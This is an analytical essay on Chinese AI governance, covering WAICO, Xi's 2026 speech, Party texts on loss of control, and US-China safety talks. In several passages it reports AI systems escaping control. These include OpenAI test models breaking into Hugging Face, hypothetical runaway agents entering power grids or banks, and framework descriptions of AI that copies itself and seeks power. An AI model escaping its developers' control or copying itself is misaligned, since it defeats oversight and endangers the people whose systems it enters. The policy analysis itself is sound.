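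The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO, which is not a UN agency, as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its task is to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction. In Xinhua's Chinese report, the three words are 有益、安全、公平, so "safe" here translates *anquan*.

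These official summaries mention no particular danger and no power to test models or investigate accidents. According to Xiao, the chair's statement from the Shanghai conference was a little more specific and called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminals. But a conference statement does not bind WAICO's members.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. According to Xinhua, he also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His presence helped China present WAICO as supporting the UN. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, had larger hopes, saying that WAICO could become a leading international institution in shaping AI. If it did, it might compete with the UN for attention and money. BRICS leaders have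 already declared the UN the core of AI governance and warned against duplication.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the conference the day after the signing. His speech, published bilingually as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), covers open innovation, risk, cultural diversity and global governance. On risk, he calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and says AI must always remain under human control. Near the end, he adds that the faster AI advances, the sooner countries must improve their measures against loss of control.

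He criticises the United States in the same passage in which he warns about risk. He says countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and should not place their own security above that of others. The two points fit together more neatly in Chinese because he uses the same word, *anquan*, to demand safe AI and to object to security restrictions. A government that endorsed the whole passage would both support safeguards on AI and criticise American export controls.

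In another sentence, Xi says in Chinese that China gives development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重), but in the official English version, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". A foreign delegate who read only the English would think China was more cautious than Xi said in Chinese.

Xi says the UN has an "important role", while the Fudan scholars call it the "main channel" (主渠道). Xi's wording leaves more room for the new organisation in Shanghai.

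He also said China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. It would set up centres for applying AI with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and introduce a Chinese AI weather-warning system in 30 countries. He said such cooperation should prevent a "new historical injustice" in AI.

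The training offer is modest. Split equally among 130 developing countries, the 5,000 places would let each send fewer than eight people a year. Yao and colleagues warn that cooperation must go beyond equipment purchases, platform access and short courses, and that poor countries need lasting institutions and their own engineers. By that standard, the regional centres will matter much more than the training places.

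### Encircling the cities

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, is blunt about the strategic benefits to China of releasing open models. *China's AI Strategy*, a translation of his September 2025 essay, compares these releases to Mao Zedong's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which Mao's forces built up strength in rural areas before attacking the cities. In Di's analogy, American companies with closed models hold the cities, while China uses its free models to win over developers and poorer countries.

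Di argues that Americans treat AI like a Daoist search for immortality and expect a general model to achieve sudden enlightenment. He says Chinese companies are more like old craftsmen who improve mines, ports and hospitals one at a time. He suspects that the singularity, the point at which AI would far surpass human abilities, may never come. On that assumption, the contest will depend on who uses whose technology, so Di wants China to adopt a "land-grabbing" mentality in third countries, using subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to win customers for its AI, even at a loss.

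Di's audience may include people with influence, since he meets officials from the Foreign Ministry and the state planning commission. But his argument depends heavily on the singularity not arriving, because a large share of the African market would not protect China from very powerful AI systems. Chinese companies seem less sure than he is that it won't arrive. Xiao reports that by September 2026 the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai were talking publicly about artificial general intelligence and how to test it for safety.

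Yao supports the same policy for gentler reasons. Yao says that open models such as DeepSeek's give developing countries cheap access to AI, and that China should help those countries be heard when states write the rules. Rules that reflected their concerns would also tend to favour cheap, open technology, which China supplies.

Chinese models are already widely used abroad. According to the 2026 Fudan report, Alibaba had released more than 400 open models in its Qwen series by February, and Hugging Face users had downloaded them over a billion times. A Ugandan team used Qwen 3 to build Sunflower, which works in 31 Ugandan languages and serves government offices, clinics and schools. In Malaysia, the company Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models.

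It is less clear how much influence this gives China. Alibaba cannot switch off a model that the Ugandans have already downloaded, and the Ugandans could later rebuild Sunflower on another base model. This independence is a large part of the attraction, especially since Washington's June 2026 export controls temporarily cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. China probably gains more lasting influence when a country also buys Chinese chips and cloud services, which are expensive to replace.

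The models can also carry Chinese censorship. The China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Those from DeepSeek and Zhipu named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. A country that retrains such a model in its own language can change these responses, but only if it notices the censorship.

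The Fudan scholars make a similar complaint about American technology. They warn that models trained mostly in English carry Western values into other societies, and that a country that adopts one company's system early may find it very costly to leave. Both concerns also apply to a country that takes all its technology from China, which Di presumably hopes many countries will do.

### WAICO and Pax Silica

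Many foreign observers see WAICO as a Chinese bloc. George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, says in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) that WAICO can be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, a supply-chain grouping the United States launched in late 2025. Pax Silica's signatories include Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India.

The organisation cannot have begun as a reply to Pax Silica, because Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, some months before Pax Silica existed. Pax Silica may still have given China a reason to finish setting it up quickly and to sign up as many countries as it could. The two camps also overlap, since India has joined Pax Silica and belongs to BRICS, which wants the UN at the centre of AI governance.

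China replies that anyone may join WAICO. A month before the signing, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) carried an official invitation to "all parties". Yao and colleagues call the principle 去阵营化, roughly "no blocs". They say that Chinese projects should be open to every willing country, and that China should not require partners to break with another camp or adopt its political system or rules in return for help.

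This answers the charge of exclusion fairly well in principle, but it doesn't fit easily with Di's advice to use diplomatic pressure. A country that gives in to such pressure has not chosen freely between two technologies, even if no treaty bars it from buying American technology.

The Fudan report mistakenly includes nearly the same passage twice, in consecutive paragraphs. The first version says that the United States has moved to an alliance-based "blockade" (封锁) and that a "de-Sinicised" circle is hardening. The second has "management" (管理) in place of "blockade" and "autonomous" in place of "de-Sinicised". It looks like a milder version meant to replace the first, which suggests that the report's authors or editors thought about how to describe the American side.

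Xiao does not defend WAICO in these terms. She notes that some people in American policy circles see it as a response to Pax Silica, and worries that this perception adds to the distrust between the two governments. A Chinese success in Shanghai can also complicate matters for someone who wants talks with Washington.

### Instead of Washington or as well

Few Chinese scholars say openly that work at the UN should replace talks with the United States, but the preference shows in where they put their effort and hopes. Xue Lan of Tsinghua expects little more from Washington, so he puts more weight on China's own leadership. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University object to treating AI as a second Cold War between two powers. Di's plan would hardly require talks, because he expects customers in other countries to decide the contest.

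China has a practical reason to prefer large forums, since in bilateral talks it faces a United States with more computing power and more of the leading models. At the UN, China can gather well over a hundred supporters for a resolution, and the United States may decide that joining them is less damaging than staying out.

Others want both US-China talks and a role for the UN. Cai and Sun would have the two countries reach understandings first and then bring them into the UN. Yao and colleagues want the US-China government dialogue on AI to continue and become a central part of the two countries' relations. They admit that the UN is short of resources, slow to carry out decisions and limited in its ability to coordinate great powers. They see it as a coordinator that can help states build their abilities, alongside regional bodies and smaller groups.

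This is the stronger position, because the UN can do little about frontier AI if the two countries that build most of it refuse to cooperate. But it doesn't settle whether talks between China and the United States should come before talks at the UN. If the two countries agree privately and then bring a text to the UN, other governments can accept or reject it but will find it hard to change. If all governments negotiate from the start, the two powers may avoid making any significant commitments.

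### Speed and secrets

The talks on autonomous weapons show how slow a universal forum can be. States have discussed these weapons under a UN convention since 2014 and still have no binding agreement. The talks work by consensus, so a few objectors can block an agreement, as the Fudan scholars themselves point out.

With AI, there is less time than that. The next big meeting of the UN's Global Dialogue is expected to take place in New York in 2027, about a year after the one in Geneva. Yao and colleagues cite an estimate that the difficulty of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every seven months. At that rate, the difficulty would more than triple between the two meetings.

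Secrecy is a harder problem for large forums. If a Chinese AI agent escaped into the American electricity grid, the two governments could not safely tell every other UN member about a weakness that engineers had not yet repaired. WAICO would be no easier, since Washington would be unlikely to describe its grid to an organisation that includes Russia and Iran. Detailed talks on AI in nuclear command, and tests that reveal what an unreleased model can do, would also require secrecy.

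But an agreement between two powers can also harm other countries. Washington wants to keep powerful models away from criminals. If China and the United States agreed to stop publishing such models, the team behind Sunflower could lose access to future versions of its base model without anyone in Uganda having a say. The two governments might also promise to warn each other about escaped agents but overlook other countries, even though an agent could just as easily end up in an Indonesian bank's systems.

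A universal rule could cover that last case without exposing many secrets. It might require a government to warn any country whose systems an AI agent from its territory has entered. The UN could adopt the rule, and only the two governments involved in an incident would need the details. Neither the UN's dialogue nor WAICO has created such a duty so far. The closest proposal in the Fudan report is a planned AI safety network between China and ASEAN, which would cover model testing, risk warnings, deepfake detection and emergency response.

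## What the Party leadership has signalled since 2023

Chinese diplomats ask other governments to help keep AI under human control, but it is harder to tell whether the Party's leaders think AI might escape that control. They may believe this, or they may find "AI safety" a convenient name for policing the internet and a respectable way to criticise the United States. The leaders don't publish their discussions, so outsiders have to infer their views by comparing short official texts with what the ministries did next.

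### From the Politburo to the Third Plenum

On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen officials, called for attention to developing artificial general intelligence (重视通用人工智能发展) and to preventing risks (重视防范风险), which it did not name. On 30 May the Central National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, called for better governance of the *anquan* of network data and AI (网络数据人工智能安全治理). Few Chinese bodies have more authority than these two, but each gave the subject only a clause. The commission's mention of network data suggests that it had leaks and hacking in mind at least as much as AI escaping human control.

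That July the CAC and six other agencies issued interim rules for generative AI. The CAC had published its draft before the Politburo's April meeting, so the Politburo's remark can't have prompted the rules. They require a safety assessment for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, a requirement that mainly reflects concern about content.

Xi came closer to addressing the fear of losing control of AI in October 2023, when he used his Global AI Governance Initiative to ask countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found the same idea in ethical norms that an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology had issued two years earlier, in September 2021.

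Sheehan is more cautious about an older official phrase, "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). He thinks that for years leaders used it to mean national security and China's sovereign control over AI. The word for "controllable" also appears in 自主可控, "independent and controllable", which describes technology that foreigners cannot cut off. Yang Jianlei uses it in this sense in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a discussion in *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿), a sister journal of *Qiushi*. So an official who asks for controllable AI may want AI that stays under human control, or AI that China does not have to buy from Americans. The term 失控, "loss of control", is much clearer, so it is a better one to look for.

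The next major text came from the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Central Committee that sets economic and social policy about once every five years. In July 2024 it decided to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" (建立人工智能安全监管制度), in the official English version. Sheehan's more literal translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system".

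Sheehan's best evidence is the clause's position in a passage on public safety, after disaster relief, food and drug safety, and protection against biological dangers. The Central Committee dealt with AI-generated content in a different section. Sheehan is therefore confident that the clause concerns harm on the scale of an epidemic or an industrial disaster, rather than censorship.

Official explanations in the following weeks were less clear. One mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An opinion article in *People's Daily* came closer to addressing frontier risks, calling for "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep general-purpose large models controllable. The Central Committee had decided that China needed a system of supervision but didn't say who would run it or what it would forbid.

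### Davos and the 2025 study session

Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. According to the English quotation in MIRI's memo, he warned that "reckless competition among countries" in AI would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He offered to discuss robust rules under the United Nations.

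Ding's warning is one of the most senior on record, but he gave it to foreign politicians and executives the day after Trump returned to office. He was warning about a race between countries, which a leader could dislike either because it might produce an AI system nobody can stop or because China was behind. His offer to discuss rules at the UN did not oblige any Chinese ministry to act.

The Politburo's study session of 25 April 2025 is better evidence, since its audience was the leadership. At these sessions, members hear from an expert and Xi then gives instructions. Xi said that AI brings 前所未遇风险挑战, "risks and challenges never met before", and asked for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应). Officials normally use such language for floods and chemical leaks, so he was probably not describing censorship.

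Most of the official account, however, is about catching up. Xi said China still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technology and should rely on itself. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, later opened an essay on AI with a line from this session, which Caixin reproduces. In that line, Xi tells officials to "firmly hold the initiative" (牢牢掌握主动权, slightly shortened) in both developing and governing AI.

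In Shanghai in July 2026, fifteen months after the study session, Xi again called for the monitoring and emergency systems and spoke of 防范失控, "preventing loss of control". In its commentary on the speech, Xinhua credited China with practical steps to stop runaway AI from harming human welfare, and named the amended Cybersecurity Law and the rules on deepfakes and generative AI. But Xi still used the言 phrase 推动构建, "promote the building of", for the monitoring and emergency systems, which suggests that they were not yet in place.

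### The frameworks, the plan and the law

The CAC's specialists have described loss of control in more detail than Party leaders have. In September 2024, two months after the Third Plenum, a national standards committee that the CAC supervises published the first AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架). Its entry on 未来脱离控制 ("escaping control in the future") covers AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for power. An American safety institute could have written the entry, but it came near the end of a long list of risks that began with flawed algorithms and bad data.

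Version 2.0 of the framework followed in September 2025 and made preventing loss of control (防范失控) part of a general principle. It also sorted risks into those inherent in the technology, those from using it, and those that its use sets off in society. Xi used the regulator's vocabulary in July 2026 when he spoke of "endogenous and derivative risks" (内生和衍生风险), so the framework's ideas had probably reached his speechwriters. However, both versions are guidance, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law.

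The 15th Five-Year Plan has far more authority, and ministries and provinces must carry it out. In the passage Yang quotes, it calls for deeper and wider use of AI+ and for a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Central Committee also asked for better AI laws, policies and ethical rules. It listed AI with biology, nuclear technology, space and the deep sea among the newer fields in which China must build its capacity for national security. Including AI in this list marks it as a serious matter, but these are also fields in which China fears other countries.

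China went furthest with the amended Cybersecurity Law of January 2026. Article 20 moved into national law what ministries had covered in their own rules, and the amendments also raised the penalties. According to the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng, a network operator can now be fined 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if it neglects its security duties and the consequences are especially serious. The managers directly responsible can be fined 1 million yuan.

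These fines punish harm that has already happened. Article 20 requires the state to strengthen monitoring but does not specify which abilities AI companies' models must not have. The Supreme People's Court's guidance of September 2026 deals mostly with more familiar wrongs, such as using a digital copy of someone without consent or leaving a defamatory AI answer online after a complaint. The court also asks judges to consider how autonomous and transparent a system was when deciding who is liable, which could one day matter in a case about an escaped AI agent.

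### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's essay of 13 September 2026 appeared in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信) under a title that begins 全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障, roughly "build a solid AI *anquan* barrier on all sides". The essay is excellent evidence of what worries the MSS, but weaker evidence of what worries Xi, because Chen is on the Central Committee but not the Politburo.

The table follows Chen's order and uses his text as the financial news site JRJ reproduced it. The last column is an inference from his examples.

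| Chen's heading | What he describes | Who does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 系统性影响政治安全环境: systemic effects on political security | China has over 500 million users of AI products, and enemies can mass-produce rumours and fake videos cheaply | Hostile forces |
| 颠覆性升级网络攻防态势: disruptive escalation in cyber conflict | Finding software flaws becomes an industry, and AI fights AI | Foreign states and other organisations |
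| 规模性放大窃密泄密风险: spying and leaks on a larger scale | Spies profile their targets with AI, and Chinese users give sensitive data to foreign products | Foreign agencies and careless users |
| 垄断性加剧科技发展失衡: monopoly that worsens technological imbalance | Certain countries restrict equipment, standards and models | Foreign governments and companies |
| 结构性冲击社会治理体系: structural shocks to social governance | Opaque algorithms magnify prejudice, and laws lag behind | Faulty systems, people who poison data, slow regulators |
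| 根本性变革军事斗争形态: fundamental change in warfare | The side with better algorithms sees, judges and strikes more precisely | Armed forces |

In nearly every row, people use AI against China or use it badly. The fifth row comes closest to an accident, but Chen is writing there about unfair decisions and unclear responsibility, not about a system that resists correction. He mentions the popular agent OpenClaw, by its Chinese nickname "Lobster", as a tool that might let outsiders take over a user's device. He does not discuss what the agent might do by itself, which a safety researcher would also have asked about.

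The second risk Chen describes is the most useful for anyone who wants talks. He names Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as the start of a new stage and says that "some countries and organisations" can already find flaws in bulk and link them into a complete attack. Washington also wants to keep such models away from criminals and terrorists, so the two governments could discuss the threat from organisations. But Chen lists countries first, and the United States is very likely among them.

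Chen makes the containment charge under his fourth risk, where he accuses the countries that lead in AI theory, model design and computing power of using that lead, in the name of "safeguarding national security", to stop others from catching up. He objects to their entity lists, technology controls, hold on industry standards and closed models. He puts their "national security" in quotation marks, but under his first risk he uses the same word for security, *anquan*, three times without them, for China's political, institutional and ideological security.

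Chen's second and fourth risks are hard to reduce together. Anthropic kept Mythos closed because the model was so good at finding software flaws. That decision added to the fourth risk, but releasing the model to everyone would have made the second worse. A Chinese negotiator who raised both risks in Washington would have to say which mattered more.

Chen's list also resembles the six threats to China in his April essay for *Qiushi*, which Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists as foreign-backed subversion, hegemonic coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and technological rivalry between the great powers. Four of the six return in the September essay with AI added. He seems to have asked how AI changes the threats his ministry already handles, which do not include laboratory accidents. The absence of loss of control from his headings is therefore weaker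 evidence about the leadership's views than it seems.

### An "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

Two months later, *Qiushi* published a claim that Chen had not made. In the 16 November issue, Qing Yuan (青原) writes in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), "How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance", that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (前沿模型已有脱离人类约束的迹象). Qing adds that during an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival (威胁人类生存).

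The journal gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan. Party publications often use pen names for articles written on behalf of an editorial office or a writing group, and Qing Yuan may be one. The article carries less authority than a text by Xi, whose writing opens most issues of the journal. But it ran in the print edition, where editors choose every phrase with care.

The passage comes at the end of a paragraph on risks that cross borders. Qing first describes forged recordings of politicians, then automated attacks on city water and power systems, then the danger that a military algorithm's mistake could escalate a conflict. The sentence about survival opens with 更令人警惕的是 ("more alarming still"), so Qing ranks this danger above the others.

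Readers disagree about what Qing's term 智能爆发 means. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take it loosely as an "intelligence burst", meaning a surge of progress. The English technical term "intelligence explosion" is usually translated as 智能爆炸. It refers to an AI system that improves itself faster and faster, so that its abilities soon far exceed people's. Qing may not have meant exactly this, but Qing's previous paragraph describes advanced agents that keep evolving by themselves (持续自我进化), which favours the stronger reading. The passage warns about human survival under either reading.

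Qing's remedies are much milder than the warning, and most of them address other problems:

- researchers should develop and share tools that find software flaws, spot deepfakes and assess risks;
- each country should choose rules that suit it, leave industry room to experiment and set red lines that nobody may cross;
- richer countries should give poorer ones computing power, training and simpler AI tools;
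- countries that distrust each other should start with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief.

If AI might soon pursue its own goals and threaten human survival, a joint weather service is a slow way to prepare. Qing argues that rivalry rules out a full agreement for now, so governments need small successes to build trust. That is a reasonable diplomatic argument, but Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao would start with the AI risks themselves. Qing repeats Xi's demand that AI stay under human control, but doesn't say what the red lines are or who should stop a laboratory that crosses one.

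Qing also makes the containment charge, accusing "individual countries" of treating everything in AI as a security matter, imposing repeated rounds of export controls and forming small clubs outside the UN. Qing writes that this has damaged trust and held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Like Chen, Qing sees American policy as an obstacle to safety, but Qing also counts AI itself among the dangers.

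According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Sheehan's reading is favoured by the digest of the article that *Qiushi*'s website published on 27 November, which kept the sentence about survival unchanged and in the same prominent place. The editors kept the challenges but cut the remedies and the complaint about export controls, so they could easily have cut that sentence too if it had embarrassed someone senior.

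Other pieces from the same publishing house show that the subject is unsettled. In June, Yang wrote in *Red Flag Manuscripts* that panic about machines replacing humans came from ignorance of the technology and could lead to strategic misjudgment. He sees AI as a tool of production, without consciousness or judgment of its own. On 19 July, two days after Xi spoke of preventing loss of control, a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website explained the speech with examples of biased algorithms, filter bubbles and misused data, but left out loss of control.

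Five days later the site published nearly the opposite view. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), Zhong Yan compares the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to a student who leaves the exam hall to search the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong reports Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, includes the views of the sceptic Yann LeCun, and concludes that more and more people see the risk as real.

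Zhong also answers Yang, without naming him, by arguing that an AI system can be dangerous without malice or consciousness. If it pursues one goal with enough tools, it can combine hundreds of harmless-looking steps into something its designers never imagined. Zhong then cites the accident to argue that the United States leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. But Zhong also opposes refusing to develop AI, and thinks the European Union regulates too strictly. Zhong seems both to believe in the danger and to enjoy blaming a rival for it.

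*People's Daily* had already covered superintelligence in January, when its commentator Peng Fei discussed it with the scientist Zeng Yi in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026). The November article was therefore not the first discussion of the idea in central Party media, but it was new for a *Qiushi* author to state the danger to human survival in the journal's print edition.

### Two readings of the record

Sheehan and the China Media Project's Alex Colville disagree about what these signals mean. Sheehan has argued since 2024 that Chinese concern about extreme AI risks is growing, first among elite scientists and then in policy. Colville objects that the state mainly uses *anquan* to mean political control, and that foreigners who think it refers to their own worries are partly imagining the agreement.

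Sheehan's explanation of how the idea travelled is plausible. Academics advise the Chinese government more often than company executives do, and the computer scientist Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI, was one of Huang Tiejun's co-authors on the 2021 paper about artificial general intelligence. They described an intelligence explosion and called catastrophe the default result unless people took countermeasures. Five years later much the same idea appeared in *Qiushi*. The idea therefore had respectable Chinese supporters long before the current talks with Washington. This doesn't prove that the paper led to the article, and Gao called artificial general intelligence a distant prospect at a 2024 conference.

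Colville's strongest evidence is how officials regulate AI models in practice. A company must register a model with the CAC and meet its standards before it can legally launch the model in China. Colville looked at sample test questions that one of the standards' main drafters helped write. They class advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research and public art as possible extremism. When he asked Zhipu's model about democratisation in Taiwan, it answered that no such process existed. Zhipu also regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, so a company can take part in those meetings while following China's political controls at home.

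Part of the difference between Sheehan and Colville is that Sheehan reads what leaders write, while Colville looks at what regulators enforce. Official statements since 2024 have clearly strengthened Sheehan's case. The standards committee adopted 防范失控 as a principle, Xi used the words himself, and *Qiushi* printed the warning about survival. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* concluded after Xi's Shanghai speech that he had put technical AI safety on the highest policy agenda. Several of these texts address Chinese readers, so they can't be just a show for foreigners, although the *Qiushi* article also supports China's case in global governance.

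The binding rules barely reflect this concern about AI safety. They cover political content, deepfakes, personal data and network security, much as Colville would predict, and Chen's essay puts political security first. Sheehan called the official picture mixed and noted that catching up with the United States remained a top priority. He never claimed that concern about safety had already become regulation.

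The most likely explanation is that senior leaders now take loss of control over AI seriously enough to mention it, and some probably believe the risk is real, but it has not displaced an older and better-organised concern with political order. It has become harder to argue that leaders talk about runaway AI only to serve other ends. Existing rules already gave them a pretext for censorship, so a warning about human extinction would add little.

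### The evidence that would settle it

Party leaders who feared losing control of AI would eventually have to spend money on the problem and prohibit some activities. On 1 December 2026 *People's Daily* published an essay by Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. He names system loss of control (系统失控) as a risk and recommends safety tests, audit trails and, for high-risk systems, a human backstop and controls on which ones may be deployed. He also wants "negative lists" to mark the red lines. These are the right kinds of measures, but he doesn't say which agency should run the tests or what result would count as failure.

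A binding threshold would fill one of these gaps. Different officials can take "high-risk" to mean a medical chatbot, a deepfake service or a model that copies itself. The CAC might, for example, require special tests for any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, or for any model that can break into a well-defended network without help. A company could then tell in advance whether the rule applied to it.

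Named agencies and published budgets would be almost as informative. Sheehan suggested in 2024 that outsiders should watch whether Beijing created or strengthened institutions for frontier safety, and whether regulators made laboratories' safety tests compulsory. China has since gained CnAISDA, but it is a coalition with limited resources. A government body with its own testers, computing power and the right to enter laboratories would be a much stronger sign. The lack of such a body does not prove indifference, because several parts of the state want to lead on AI and, as Sheehan points out, creating a new body requires a great deal of bargaining among them.

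Tests that can stop a release matter most, and China already has the legal procedures for them. Tests of the kind Colville describes would catch a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer about Taiwan, but they aren't designed to catch one that copies itself to an outside server. If the CAC also tested for self-copying and refused to register a model that failed, Sheehan's case would be much stronger. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments, and registration could serve as one.

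It would still come too late for some accidents. OpenAI's models, including one it had not released, reached Hugging Face while the company was testing them. A government that had studied that case would want rules for training and for use inside the laboratory, which the CAC's registration of public services doesn't cover.

According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The regulators might fear what such models could do, want to keep a valuable technology from competitors, or both. Whether they also restricted access for Chinese users would help distinguish these motives.

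## Whether safety talks can be kept apart from chip controls

Chinese supporters and critics of talks with Washington both cite the official meetings held since 2024. Supporters can point out that the two governments reached a few understandings while the chip controls were in force, and critics can reply that the United States kept tightening the controls anyway. Both points are true, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether talks can achieve much more without a deal on chips.

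### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy at the National Security Council under Biden, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials were initially cold to the idea of a first AI dialogue with the United States. They disliked the growing AI competition and the export controls. They later agreed, he thinks, because other countries expected the two powers to show leadership and China would give up little by talking. He mentions no American concession on chips.

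Diplomats led the Chinese delegation at the Geneva meeting in May 2024, but technical agencies also took part. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, which also included the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the CAC. American accounts usually describe the meeting instead as one between American experts and Chinese diplomats. Singer (2026), for example, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical specialists to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted.

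The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, which probably meant surveillance and disinformation. The Chinese objected strongly to American restrictions on their AI industry. The meeting produced no joint statement and no project, though both governments called it constructive.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Americans complained privately that the Chinese had not seriously discussed frontier risks. A few months later, the United States hosted other countries' AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China. Then Trump returned to office, and Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety. Chips therefore explain only part of the two-year gap, because for much of that time Washington did not want the talks either.

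The two governments agreed on one thing before the gap, the Lima statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. It is the best example of a safety understanding that did not depend on chips, but it was easy to reach because neither government had to give up anything it was known to want.

### Why the talks came back

Anthropic's disclosure of Claude Mythos in April 2026 revived official interest in talks, but the evidence for this is much stronger for American officials than for Chinese ones. On 24 April a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing. On 7 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry still offered no information. The ministry confirmed on 19 May, after Trump had left, that the two countries had agreed to open a dialogue.

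Geopolitechs suggests several reasons why Washington needed China. If the US government reviewed powerful models before release, American companies would slow down and Chinese ones would catch up, unless Beijing did the same. If the United States kept such models away from criminals and China did not, criminals could use Chinese ones. Washington might also want limits on both countries' use of AI in cyberwarfare or biological weapons research.

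Chinese reactions to Mythos were more mixed. Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May that some people who deal with the Chinese bureaucracy found officials badly shaken, while others found them confident that Mythos was just another cyber problem. He thought the Americans had put AI on the agenda, though he said this was not based on inside information.

In July, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They expected Washington to tighten its chip controls regardless.

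Trump sounded uncertain about what he wanted. After the Beijing summit, he told Fox News that he would like some guardrails but that it was hard to propose them to a competitor. Bessent was more definite and spoke of a protocol against misuse by non-state actors.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI under Trump. They took place in New York on 20 September as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, opposite Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. The Xinhua report in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end.

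Bessent gave more detail, telling CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline for AI incidents, according to the *Hong Kong Economic Journal*. He also wanted protocols for AI agents that get out of control and for attacks by non-state actors. Senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

He Lifeng's role matters to whether safety talks can be kept apart from chip controls because he also negotiates tariffs. Diplomats spoke for China in Geneva, but He Lifeng discussed runaway AI in New York. CCTV News quotes the Commerce Ministry as calling He and Bessent the "respective leads" (各自牵头人) of the two sides, which could mean that they lead the AI dialogue or only the trade talks around it. The English report, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), names neither man.

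The ministry's list of trade topics includes tariffs, new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of an earlier arrangement. It doesn't mention export controls, although it ends with a general reference to other shared concerns.

The leaders met at the White House four days later. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American fact sheet promised another exchange by November and a channel for incidents, but did not define an incident. Before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, a narrower category than the one Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has suggested. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* channel (2026).

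The two governments described the results rather differently, as the table shows. Its last row covers the Shenzhen meeting in November.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI intergovernmental dialogue |
| Status | Newly established | Xi said it could "continue"; the Commerce Ministry called it the first under the trade mechanism |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same, and prevent misuse together |
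| Global rules | Must not drift toward global governance | The United Nations should have a central role |
| Military decisions | Humans always involved | No mention |

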